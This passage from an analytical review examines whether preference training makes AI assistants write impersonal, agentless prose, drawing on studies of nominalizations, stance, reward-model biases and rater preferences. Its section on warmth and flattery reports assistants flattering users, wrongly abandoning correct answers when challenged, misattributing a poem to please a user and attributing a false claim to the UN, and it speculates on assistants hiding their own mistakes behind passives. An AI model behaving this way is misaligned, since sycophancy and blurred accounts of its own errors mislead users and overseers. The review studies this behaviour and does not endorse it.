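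Mahapatra divided each feature's rate in a model's output by its rate in a large sample of human text. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. The table gives the average ratio across the features for each pair of models.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
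| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

In three of the four pairs, the tuned version's average is more than double the base version's. The p-values are probably high because a few features dominate the averages. The tuned OLMo 2 used headers 2,097 times as often as the human sample, and this one feature accounts for more than four-fifths of its average of 104.60. With so few features and such extreme values, a test can easily miss a real difference, so a p-value of 0.26 doesn't show that the two versions write alike.

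The ratios also depend heavily on the human sample. Mahapatra used one sample for OLMo and another for the other models, and headers were about 800 times rarer in the first. Against the second sample, the tuned OLMo's ratio for headers would be about 2.6 instead of 2,097. The Mistral pair is also mismatched, with version 0.3 of the base model and version 0.2 of the tuned one.

Mahapatra also makes conflicting claims in the abstract, first that training on human feedback doesn't make the divergence worse, and then that "preference optimization" reshapes models' language. The data support neither claim very well, since the two Llama pairs, the only ones used to isolate the effect of human feedback, moved in opposite directions.

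Mahapatra's explanation is more useful than the test. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing, such as an analysis of remote work, while the human samples mixed many kinds of text. People also write more formally in an analysis, so assistants may seem institutional partly because users keep asking them for explanations and reports. Mahapatra calls this "context shift". It could raise the number of nominalizations in everyday use of an assistant, but it can't explain the results of Nieth and colleagues, who compared stories with stories and conversations with conversations.

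### Startari's claim that models erase agents

Agustin Startari makes the critics' charge most directly, in two papers. In *The Passive Voice in Artificial Intelligence Language*, Startari (2025) argues that language models automate a grammar that institutions once used deliberately to hide who was responsible. The paper's evidence is sample sentences such as "It is recommended that further steps be taken", with no counts or comparison with human writers or base models. One of the samples, though, names the body that decides: "No exceptions shall be made unless authorized by the committee".

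Startari thinks models write this way because they learned from legal and administrative texts. If that is right, base models would already have the habit, so the argument does not support claim 3, that the change arises in preference training.

The second paper, Startari's *Syntax Without Subject* (2025), does contain counts from 172 legal, healthcare and administrative documents. In the legal documents, 78.1 percent of the clauses that gave directions were passive. The healthcare documents had 41.7 nominalizations per 1,000 tokens, about twice as many as the legal and administrative ones. In the administrative documents, 61.9 percent of the imperative clauses had no stated or recoverable agent.

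It isn't clear how much of this text came from a model. The description of the method attributes all 172 documents to GPT-4-class models, but an appendix lists only 79 as AI-generated. Of the other 93, 63 were templates from institutions' websites and 30 were internal documents shared by organizations. Startari reports only combined figures, so readers can't compare GPT-4 with institutional writers. Other researchers can't easily calculate separate figures, because licensing terms prevent the release of the full collection.

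High counts would be normal in these genres even if a model had written every document. One of the paper's examples of an erased agent is "The following data shall be retained for regulatory purposes", and privacy policies written by people contain many sentences like it. Startari also had nine professionals in law, healthcare and compliance judge a sample of the most agentless instructions without knowing where they came from. They found 81 percent acceptable for a standard document in their field. Startari takes this as evidence that readers accept authority without a source, but it also shows that the wording is ordinary in those fields.

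Counting commands as agentless also inflates the count. "Confirm identity documentation prior to approval" has no written subject, but an English command is normally addressed to its reader. A new employee who reads this sentence in an onboarding guide will reasonably conclude that checking the documents is part of the job. The sentence doesn't say who gives the approval, but a search for commands without subjects won't detect that omission.

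Startari goes further than the other studies in one respect, by checking whether the reader can identify who is responsible. Startari's stricter test looked for a responsible party in the surrounding paragraph, the formatting and the document's metadata, and found none for 36.3 percent of the agentless commands. This figure is similar to an agent-omission rate, but it covers only commands, and more than half of the documents in the collection came from institutions. It therefore can't show how often a model leaves out an agent or whether a person would have done so less often.

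### From constructions to missing agents

GPT-4o's combination of more nominalizations and fewer agentless passives is closer to Biber's press reviews than to his official documents, so it does not fit the classic bureaucratic profile. Readers who find its prose bureaucratic may be reacting to its long words, stacked modifiers or lack of names. The usual advice to avoid the passive voice would do little to fix these.

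An active sentence can also leave out every person involved, as gemini-2.5-flash's line about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement" does. Clark and colleagues found that newer models often use an inanimate subject with a verb that normally takes a living one. Counting passives would not detect this pattern.

The counts for GPT-4o don't establish whether it leaves out more or fewer agents than people do. Suppose that people write 20 nominalizations and 10 agentless passives per 1,000 words, and that a model writes 40 and 5. Suppose also that readers can't recover the agent in half of the passives in both texts. If they also can't recover it in one nominalization in ten, the human text has 7 unrecoverable agents (2 from nominalizations and 5 from passives) and the model's text has 6.5 (4 and 2.5). If they can't recover it in three nominalizations in ten, the human text has 11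 and the model's text has 14.5.

With these rates, the model does worse than people whenever the share of nominalizations with an unrecoverable agent is more than a quarter of the share for passives. If the model used only 1.5 times as many nominalizations as people, the lower end of the range that Carnegie Mellon University reports, the threshold would be half. The calculation also holds only if the shares are the same for people and models, and they may well not be. A model could name the agent of a nominalization, as in "the council's reduction", more or less often than a person does. Nobody has measured these shares for either.

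## First person, stance and neutrality: whether the writer disappears

Critics often complain that the writer disappears from assistant prose, which they say has no voice, takes no side and avoids "I". Researchers have measured this more directly than they have measured missing agents, partly because a program can count pronouns without working out who did what.

### Essays about money and happiness

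Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use gpt-4o-mini however they liked. Of those 55, 27 relied on it heavily and 28 used it lightly, for example to look something up. Twelve of the light users wouldn't let it write any of the essay.

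Another model, gpt-4o, then classified each essay as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. For example, if 20 percent of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 34 percent.

Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and their essays might have been neutral without it. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

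Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. If the raters in preference training are similar, their approval will do little to preserve a writer's voice. But those raters compare two answers written by a model, so they wouldn't expect either one to sound like them.

Essays by heavy users of the model had about half as many pronouns as essays by people who wrote alone, but 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the drop in pronouns as a move away from first-person argument. Their analysis of the arguments supports this, since people who wrote alone relied more on personal experience, while heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

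### Revisions of student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared models' revisions with students' own. They used 86 essays from 2021, in which students argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku.

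The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5 percent. The models cut pronouns by about 40 to 60 percent when asked for a general revision, and by 31 to 56 percent even in "minimal" edits.

That last result is good evidence about what happens when a model rewrites an essay, but weak evidence about proofreading. The prompt for a minimal edit told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is not how most people would ask for light corrections. The expert's comments also encouraged larger changes. When the researchers asked gpt-5-mini to revise only for grammar, the meaning of the essays moved about three times as far with the comments in the prompt as without them.

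One student's first draft included the sentence "I understand, however, the technology in self-driving cars is still being developed." In its minimal edit, gpt-5-mini changed this to "There are, of course, challenges. The technology is still evolving". The student also dropped the "I" when revising the essay, but the model's grammar edit kept it.

The "I" in the draft was the person who understood, not the person developing the technology. None of these versions names the developers, but "being developed" implies that somebody is developing the technology, while "evolving" doesn't. Counting pronouns detects the loss of "I" but not this change, which matters more for the question of agents.

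### Why fewer pronouns need not mean fewer agents

The researchers counted pronouns of every kind, including "it" and "they". Changing "She appealed" to "Maria appealed" lowers this count but makes the agent clearer. In a general edit of another essay, gpt-5-mini wrote that "regulators and manufacturers should prioritize rigorous testing", which names two groups without a pronoun. The same edit kept the student's first person, with "I remain wary" in the conclusion.

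Two other versions of that essay show a small loss of the first person. Where the grammar edit has "if we are not making smart choices", the minimal edit has "when poor choices are made". This is an agentless passive, but the sentence later mentions "how much alcohol we consumed", so the reader can still tell who made the choices.

The edit of the essay about the Uber crash more clearly removes people from the prose. The student wrote, "Those for self-driving cars argue that they reduce the rate of accidents", and then gave the other side's arguments. gpt-5-mini wrote, "Autonomous vehicles promise to reduce crash rates", which drops the people making the argument and makes the vehicles the subject of "promise".

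That edit shows that impersonal prose can still take a side. The student said that both sides had valid points before favoring self-driving cars, while the model's version opens with the claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions generally moved essays toward support for self-driving cars. Heavy use of a model was associated with more neutral essays in one experiment, but models made essays more one-sided in the other.

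The models' prose can also be emotional. The models used 37 to 54 percent more positive words than the students' drafts, and 24 to 38 percent more negative ones. Official prose usually avoids both, so "institutional" only partly describes the models' writing.

### Stance in ChatGPT's essays

Linguists use "stance" to mean the ways writers show their attitude to what they are saying. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 by GPT-4 on the same topics, such as boxing, fox hunting and the lottery. They searched for 140 markers of stance and checked each use by hand. The table gives the number of markers per 1,000 words.

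| Type of marker | Examples | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "perhaps", "would" | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Boosters | "certainly", "must" | 9.88 | 3.05 |
| Attitude markers | "unfortunately", "essential" | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mention | "I", "me" | 3.20 | 0.08 |
| All | | 37.55 | 12.26 |

The largest gap is in self-mention, with 250 cases in the students' essays and 6 in GPT-4's. Part of the gap in hedges comes from the word "would", which accounts for more than a third of the students' hedges, perhaps because they often discussed what would happen if the government banned something. Without "would", the gap is still large, with rates of about 13.6 for the students and 7.2 for GPT-4.

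A writer who leaves out "perhaps" and "in my opinion" presents a view as a fact, so having fewer hedges does not make the essays more neutral. GPT-4 also used "essential" 39 times, compared with 5 for the students. A sentence such as "It is essential to invest in railways" expresses a strong opinion without identifying who holds it or who should pay.

The students also left out agents. One was "of the strong opinion that fox hunting should be banned in the United Kingdom", without mentioning that Parliament would be the one to ban it. One of GPT-4's impersonal sentences does include agents, the "members of a royal family" who "engage in charitable work".

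In an earlier paper, *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, Jiang and Hyland (2024) counted how often writers addressed their readers with devices such as questions, personal asides and a "we" that includes the reader. The students used 16.99 of these per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 5.40. The word counts of the two collections match those in the stance paper exactly, so the essays are almost certainly the same and the result is not independent confirmation.

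The prompt probably made GPT-4 more impersonal. For the stance paper, Jiang and Hyland report telling it, "You are an expert in academic writing", and many academics avoid "I". The students used far more stance markers than published research articles do, which Jiang and Hyland suggest may be a sign of inexperience. A model that wrote like a published academic would therefore look evasive by comparison. The study also didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether tuning made the prose more impersonal. Jiang and Hyland attribute the difference to the text GPT-4 learned from and how it predicts words, but they didn't test either explanation.

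### Formality by default

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that models don't write more casually without the kind of prompt that may have made GPT-4 impersonal. They asked five tuned models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy, and to reason in writing before choosing. Sometimes the models had to write this reasoning as part of a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. In the neutral condition, the prompt contained only the question.

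The researchers measured formality by the rates of nominalizations, passives, long words, words of Latin origin and phrases such as "according to", and by the absence of contractions. School essays were the most formal and video scripts the least. The neutral condition was close to news and school essays on every measure. Reddit posts and video scripts had 5 to 10 times as many contractions as the neutral condition.

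With no context, the models also hedged more than in any other condition. They tended not to choose a country until the last third of their reasoning, whereas in news articles they usually chose around the middle. This does not conflict with Jiang and Hyland's result, because Trhlik and colleagues compared the same models in different contexts, not models with people.

A user who asks a bare question may therefore get something close to a school essay. But adding one line before the question and one after it was enough to change the style, so the formal register is only a default. The experiment has no human comparison, and people asked to justify such choices in writing might be formal and hesitant too. The models were also told not to call two countries equal, which could encourage hedging on a question about "vibes".

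Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the effects of context come from the original training on text, because the effects appear in models of different designs from three countries. But all five models had also been tuned in some way, so their similarity doesn't rule out tuning as a cause.

### Steering a model toward "Helper-AI"

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many thousands of components called features. Some features correspond to a recognizable topic or style. Researchers can test what a feature does by adding α × d to the model's internal state while it writes, where d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α suppresses it.

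Presa and de Oliveira studied the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both released in 2024. They compared each model's activity on phrases such as "As a language model, I" with its activity on phrases such as "I felt the cold". In each model they picked out one feature that was much more active on the first kind. Strengthening that feature intensified what they call the "institutional Helper-AI register", a style that emphasizes that the model is a program made by a company.

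Suppressing the feature in Llama didn't make the model's voice more personal. At ten different strengths, the model kept denying that it had feelings, and stronger suppression made the output break down. The researchers then suppressed the feature while strengthening another one, associated with reverence and gratitude. In 9 of 25 attempts, the model described itself in lyrical first-person terms somewhere in the answer, but only one of those answers had no disclaimer.

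Presa and de Oliveira call the feature "RLHF-loaded", after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they chose it by contrasting prompts rather than by comparing a model before and after preference training. For Llama, they even used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the base model. The feature may well reflect tuning, since a base model is unlikely to insist that it is an assistant, but this experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

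"Institutional" also has a narrow meaning here. A sentence such as "I don't have subjective experiences" has a first-person subject and hides no one's actions. The study is about how a model talks about itself, and it doesn't measure whether the same feature affects passives, nominalizations or missing agents in a report about a benefits office.

Another of the paper's results shows that prose can leave out agents without being institutional. Strengthening a different feature made Gemma's fiction more concrete, in keeping with the writers' rule "show, don't tell". Before steering, its restaurant scene began with candlelight and a woman stirring her pasta. The steered version opened with "The clink of silverware against bone china", followed by a hiss and a murmur. This opening is built from nouns and doesn't mention whoever is holding the silverware.

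### Warmth and flattery

Describing assistants as impersonal may seem odd to anyone who has heard one call a routine question brilliant. Developers also have better evidence that preference training encourages flattery than that it removes signs of the writer from the prose.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when users said they had written it or liked it. They also backed down when mildly challenged. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

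To see whether people's preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then predicted which answer people had preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the answers differ in only one feature, with a weight of 0.24, the probability that people prefer the answer with more of it is about 56 percent.

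That is roughly the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped. The effect is small in any one comparison, but training repeats the comparison many times. The same method could test whether people favor answers that leave out agents by adding a feature for whether an answer names who acted.

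The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and the jump in excessive agreement at Olmo 3's preference stage both suggest that preference training can make models too agreeable. These studies mainly concern agreement, though, and an assistant can agree with someone coldly. There is no comparable evidence that preference training removes "I" from essays.

Flattery can also lead a model to name the wrong agent. Sharma and colleagues gave assistants famous poems attributed to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. An assistant that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user did. An agent-omission rate would count the poet as stated, so it needs a separate check that the named agent is correct.

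### Personal to the user, impersonal about the world

A model could easily write in the first person and still leave out who did what. Suppose Maria asks an assistant why her housing benefit has fallen, and it has her case file. It might reply, "I'm so sorry, Maria. You've done everything right. Your benefits were cut because your payslips were lost, but I'm here to help." This reply is full of "I" and "you", but it leaves out who cut the benefits and who lost the payslips. A colder reply, "The council cut the benefits in May after its staff lost the payslips", includes both facts without using either pronoun.

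Counting all the pronouns in a conversation would mix up how the assistant addresses the user with how it describes events. A fair test would measure the two separately, in both essays and chat, because a model that rarely uses "I" in essays may use it often in conversation.

Flattery might affect which agents a model leaves out. A model that flatters a tenant might readily write, "Your landlord ignored your letters," but if the tenant was the one who ignored them, it might write, "The letters went unanswered." This is speculation, but if it is right, the model would leave out the person responsible more often when the user behaved badly than when someone else did. A general preference for formal prose wouldn't produce that difference. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same dispute twice and changing only which side the user is on.

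A similar question arises when the assistant makes a mistake. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly answered that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted this, it replied, "I apologize for the error", and said that according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization the answer was India. The apology has an "I", but "the error" doesn't specify whose error it was. GPT-4 made its first error in this reply, where it attributed its own false claim to the UN.

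Coding assistants would be a good place to study such wording, because a log records which commands they ran. After deleting a file by mistake, an assistant could write "I deleted the file", "The file was deleted" or "I'm sorry, the file was deleted". The last uses "I" but still doesn't say who deleted the file. Researchers could compare these reports with the assistant's descriptions of files that the user had deleted. If it wrote "you deleted the file" for the user's deletions but "the file was deleted" for its own, formal register would be a poor explanation for the missing agent.

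## From raters' preferences to a model's habits

Claim 4 is that raters or reward models favor answers that omit agents. Nobody appears to have tested it with pairs of answers that differ only in whether they name the agent. Researchers have tested related features, including particular words, jargon, vagueness and the phrase "rather than". Their results are relevant to claim 4 because training can turn a slight preference, which raters may not notice, into a strong habit.

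### How training magnifies a slight preference

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If two answers have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The gap between two scores can also be calculated from the probability P that raters prefer the first response, as ln(P/(1 − P)). If raters prefer one wording 52.4 percent of the time, the gap is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

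The assistant then learns to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. The best possible model under this rule satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum.

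A case with only two wordings shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a model can either omit the agent or name it, and omits it with probability p₀ before training and p afterward. If omission earns Δ more reward, training looks for the p that maximizes

pΔ − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + Δ/β

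Training therefore multiplies the odds of omission by exp(Δ/β). With a gap of 0.096 and β = 0.05, the odds rise about 6.8-fold. A model that omitted the agent 20 percent of the time before training (odds of 0.25) would omit it about 63 percent of the time afterward (odds of about 1.7). With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 2.6-fold, and the same model would omit the agent about 40 percent of the time. The table gives results for other starting rates.

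| Share before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 23% | 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 55% | 72% | 87% |

A model that almost never omits the agent before preference training will still rarely do so afterward, even with a small β. Preference training therefore mostly strengthens habits the model already has from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

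These figures depend on several assumptions, above all that the reward model reproduces the raters' gap exactly. If it exaggerated a 52.4 percent preference into a 60 percent one, the gap would be about 0.41, and with β = 0.1 the habit would rise from 20 percent to 94 percent. If it did not reflect the preference at all, the habit would stay at 20 percent. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, but developers usually stop earlier. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, which developers often adjust.

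The example also attributes the whole gap to a single choice of wording. If ten independent choices in an answer shared the gap equally, each would have a gap of 0.0096. With β = 0.05, a model that used a wording 20 percent of the time would increase its use to only 23 percent.

A model can also come to omit agents more often because raters prefer a different trait that accompanies omission. Suppose half of a model's answers sound expert, and it omits the agent in 40 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, or 25 percent overall. If raters prefer the expert-sounding answer in 52.4 percent of comparisons with the other kind, and β is 0.1, the share of expert-sounding answers rises from 50 to 72 percent. The model then omits the agent in about 32 percent of its answers. In this case claim 3 would be true and claim 4 false.

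### Raters and the words models overuse

The figure of 52.4 percent comes from Juzek and Ward. In their comparison of the base and tuned Llama models, "nuanced" rose the most. Two of the other top words are nominalizations. "Reliance" went from 1.2 to 40.1 uses per million words, and "generalizability" from 2.4 to 78.5. "Reliance on self-reported data" can leave out who relied on the data, but "the generalizability of the results" describes a property, which has no agent. The suffix rule in pseudobibeR would count only "generalizability" as a nominalization.

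Two words are enough to show that tuning can introduce abstract nouns that scientists use less, but not that nominalizations rose in general. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the scientists did.

For the experiment with raters, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 real abstracts to keywords and the tuned Llama write 500 new abstracts from each list. They dropped any new abstract containing a notorious word such as "delve" or "realm". They scored the rest by how many of the favored words each contained, giving more weight to words that had risen more, and kept the 30 pairs of similar length with the largest difference in score.

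Excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4 percent of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also ran a regression that accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the share of choices differs from zero rather than from 50 percent, the share expected if raters had no preference. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the observed 52.4 percent is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 and is compatible with no preference.

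A 95 percent interval for the preference runs from about 49.3 to 55.5 percent. In the worked example, with β = 0.1, the lower end would reduce a 20 percent habit to 16 percent, and the upper end would raise it to 69 percent. Measuring a preference precisely enough to predict a model's habits would take far more than 30 pairs.

One unplanned comparison suggests that a favored word can make a text less appealing. Participants chose the version with more of the favored words 46.6 percent of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. They may have noticed the word and disliked it. Few readers notice an agentless clause that way, so raters might be less likely to dislike one, but nobody has tested this.

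Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the two versions might also have differed in sentence structure. Participants who seemed to prefer certain words could have been responding partly to the nouns and passives around them. Juzek and Ward published all 30 pairs, so someone could count the missing agents in each version and test whether the counts predict participants' choices.

### Jargon and vagueness

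In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Two of the features they tested, jargon and vagueness, are closer to institutional prose.

The researchers used GPT-4o to answer a question, rewrite the answer with more of the feature, and then rewrite the result with less of it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, since a rewrite and an original answer might differ in other ways. In an example about exercise, the plain version mentions "healthy blood pressure and body weight", and the version with jargon "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Three of the paper's authors judged vagueness, because the questions required knowledge of research on language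 processing.

For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Random choices would disagree about half the time, so the reward models' choices on these pairs gave almost no useful information about what people preferred.

The reward models were close to neutral on unnecessary jargon, scoring the version with jargon higher in 47.5 percent of pairs. People clearly disliked it and chose that version in only 20.9 percent. The reward models did favor vagueness, scoring the vague answer higher in about 61 percent of pairs.

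On average across the study's five features (length, lists, flattery, jargon and vagueness), having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. These averages don't show the correlations for jargon or vagueness alone. The four reward models also learned from the same collection of preference data, so they are not independent cases.

Some of the disagreement may come from that collection. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may also be more accurate or more complete. A reward model that attributes the raters' preference for accuracy to the terms will still score them highly in inaccurate answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that such overlaps partly explain why people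 treated jargon so differently in the controlled pairs.

Reward models could learn in the same way to favor prose that omits agents. If the best-informed answers in a collection tend to read like official reports, a reward model may learn to reward that style. This is only an inference from the results for jargon. In the exercise example, the rewrite adds the nominalization "normalization", but neither version omits a person or institution that did something.

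Bharadwaj and colleagues also found a repair that needs fairly little data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer over the altered one. With 1,000 or fewer such examples for each feature, the reward model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

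The same repair could work for missing agents, but it would need carefully chosen examples. Deleting an agent that the previous sentence named does no harm, and a reward model that learned to penalize every such deletion would push assistants toward tedious repetition. The study also did not train an assistant with a repaired reward model, so it can't show how much the assistant's writing would improve.

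### The phrase "rather than"

Research papers on language processing used "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for the cause in preference data, reward models and successive versions of one open model. Their study is the most complete attempt to trace a construction from raters' choices to a model's habits, although the phrase has no particular connection with agentless prose.

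They began with four public collections of paired answers. The odds ratio in the table measures how much the phrase raises the odds that the judge chose an answer, adjusted for length. The last column converts this ratio into the implied preference between two answers of equal length when only one has the phrase.

| Preference data | Judge | Odds ratio for "rather than" | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
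| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Tülu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 52% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 58% |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 55% |

Human raters favored answers containing "rather than" more than the GPT judges did. This counts against blaming such habits only on models that judge other models. However, the comparison adjusts only for length. Writers who draw careful distinctions may use "rather than" more, so the raters could have been rewarding that care.

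Zamaraeva and colleagues tested the phrase "rather than" separately from the rest of the answer by scoring 424 sentences from research papers with four open reward models. Each sentence had three versions: the original, one without the "rather than" clause, and one with a different clause of the same length that made no contrast. All four models scored the original higher on average than the shortened version. But adding the replacement clause produced between 54 and 70 percent of the same gain, so the extra text accounted for much of the apparent preference for "rather than".

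The original still beat the version with the replacement clause in about 70 percent of cases. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that this may not reflect a preference for contrast, because the two clauses also differed in content and each sentence had only one replacement.

The result for length matters for any test of missing agents. "The benefits were cut by the council" is three words longer than "The benefits were cut", so a reward model that gives higher scores to longer text may prefer it whether or not the model also rewards named agents. This effect works against claim 4, since it would lead models to add "by" phrases. To control for length, a test could compare "by the council" with another three-word phrase, such as "in the spring".

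Zamaraeva and colleagues then looked at Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after each stage of its training. Each version wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The table shows how many of these papers contained "rather than" and, in parentheses, how often the phrase appeared per 1,000 words.

| Source of titles and abstracts | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After verifiable-reward training |
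|---|---|---|---|
| 45 papers from 2019 | 3 (0.04) | 6 (0.09) | 3 (0.04) |
| 46 papers from 2026 | 11 (0.44) | 12 (0.22) | 13 (0.21) |

There is no sign of a lasting rise in the phrase's use after supervised fine-tuning, although Tülu 3's own preference data slightly favored it. Even a real preference for a phrase in the data does not guarantee that the model will use it more often.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, though. With β = 0.1, an odds ratio of 1.09 would multiply the odds of using the phrase by about 2.4. That would raise the 3 papers to about 6 or 7, close to the actual 6, and the 11 papers to about 20, well above the actual 12. The check is rough at best because the preference data came from general requests to an assistant, while the model was writing research papers.

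Commercial models used the phrase far more often. When they wrote from the 2019 titles and abstracts, Claude models used it about 0.7 to 0.9 times per 1,000 words, and OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used it almost 2 times per 1,000 words. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the companies' preference data and training goals, which aren't public, are the cause. Their evidence from Tülu 3 can't confirm this, but it suggests that preference training doesn't necessarily produce the habit.

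They offer an explanation that could also apply to missing agents. A rater comparing two short answers sees a construction once or twice, where it does no harm, but never sees it repeated throughout a long document. Two of them labeled uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. They found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but estimated that about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that would annoy a given reader. Similarly, one "it was decided" hardly hinders a reader, but a long report that never names who decided anything may be useless to someone who wants to complain, and raters comparing short answers would not see that problem.

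Developers' instructions may matter too. UltraFeedback randomly assigned models a principle to follow in their answers, such as helpfulness or honesty. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15 percent and lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32 percent. Because the assignment was random, the instruction probably caused these differences. An instruction to be neutral might similarly affect how often models name agents, which the same design could test.

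Claims about one construction may not apply to another. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) attributes the related pattern "This is not a course. It is a journey" to preference training, but acknowledges that this is an inference from studies of words. In its small sample, Claude models used such corrections about twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If both differences are real, a single preference that applied equally everywhere would not be enough to explain them.

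### Reading preferences from the data

A rater's choice rarely shows which feature of an answer led to it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first alphabetically. A standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. Similarly, if a rater chooses an accurate, well-organized answer that also omits an agent, that choice alone gives the model no evidence that the omission was irrelevant.

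Their remedy is to have a language model list possible reasons for people's choices, condense these into a few named dimensions, and show people its inferences so they can correct them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, the dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and people's corrections could improve them further. But the dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation among chatbot answers, compared with 14 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. People may also be unable to correct an inference about grammar they never noticed.

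Other methods look for preferences in existing data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns choices between paired answers into written principles that seem to explain them. These principles tend to be broad, such as preferring answers with specifics, so they would probably not show whether raters prefer sentences that name an agent.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues describe a method that finds narrower features. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and use a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into a few components. A language model then compares example pairs and describes each component in words. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

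Movva and colleagues applied this to seven preference datasets. None of the features they report concerns passives, nominalizations or missing agents. Several describe tone, and these come closest to testing whether raters like institutional prose.

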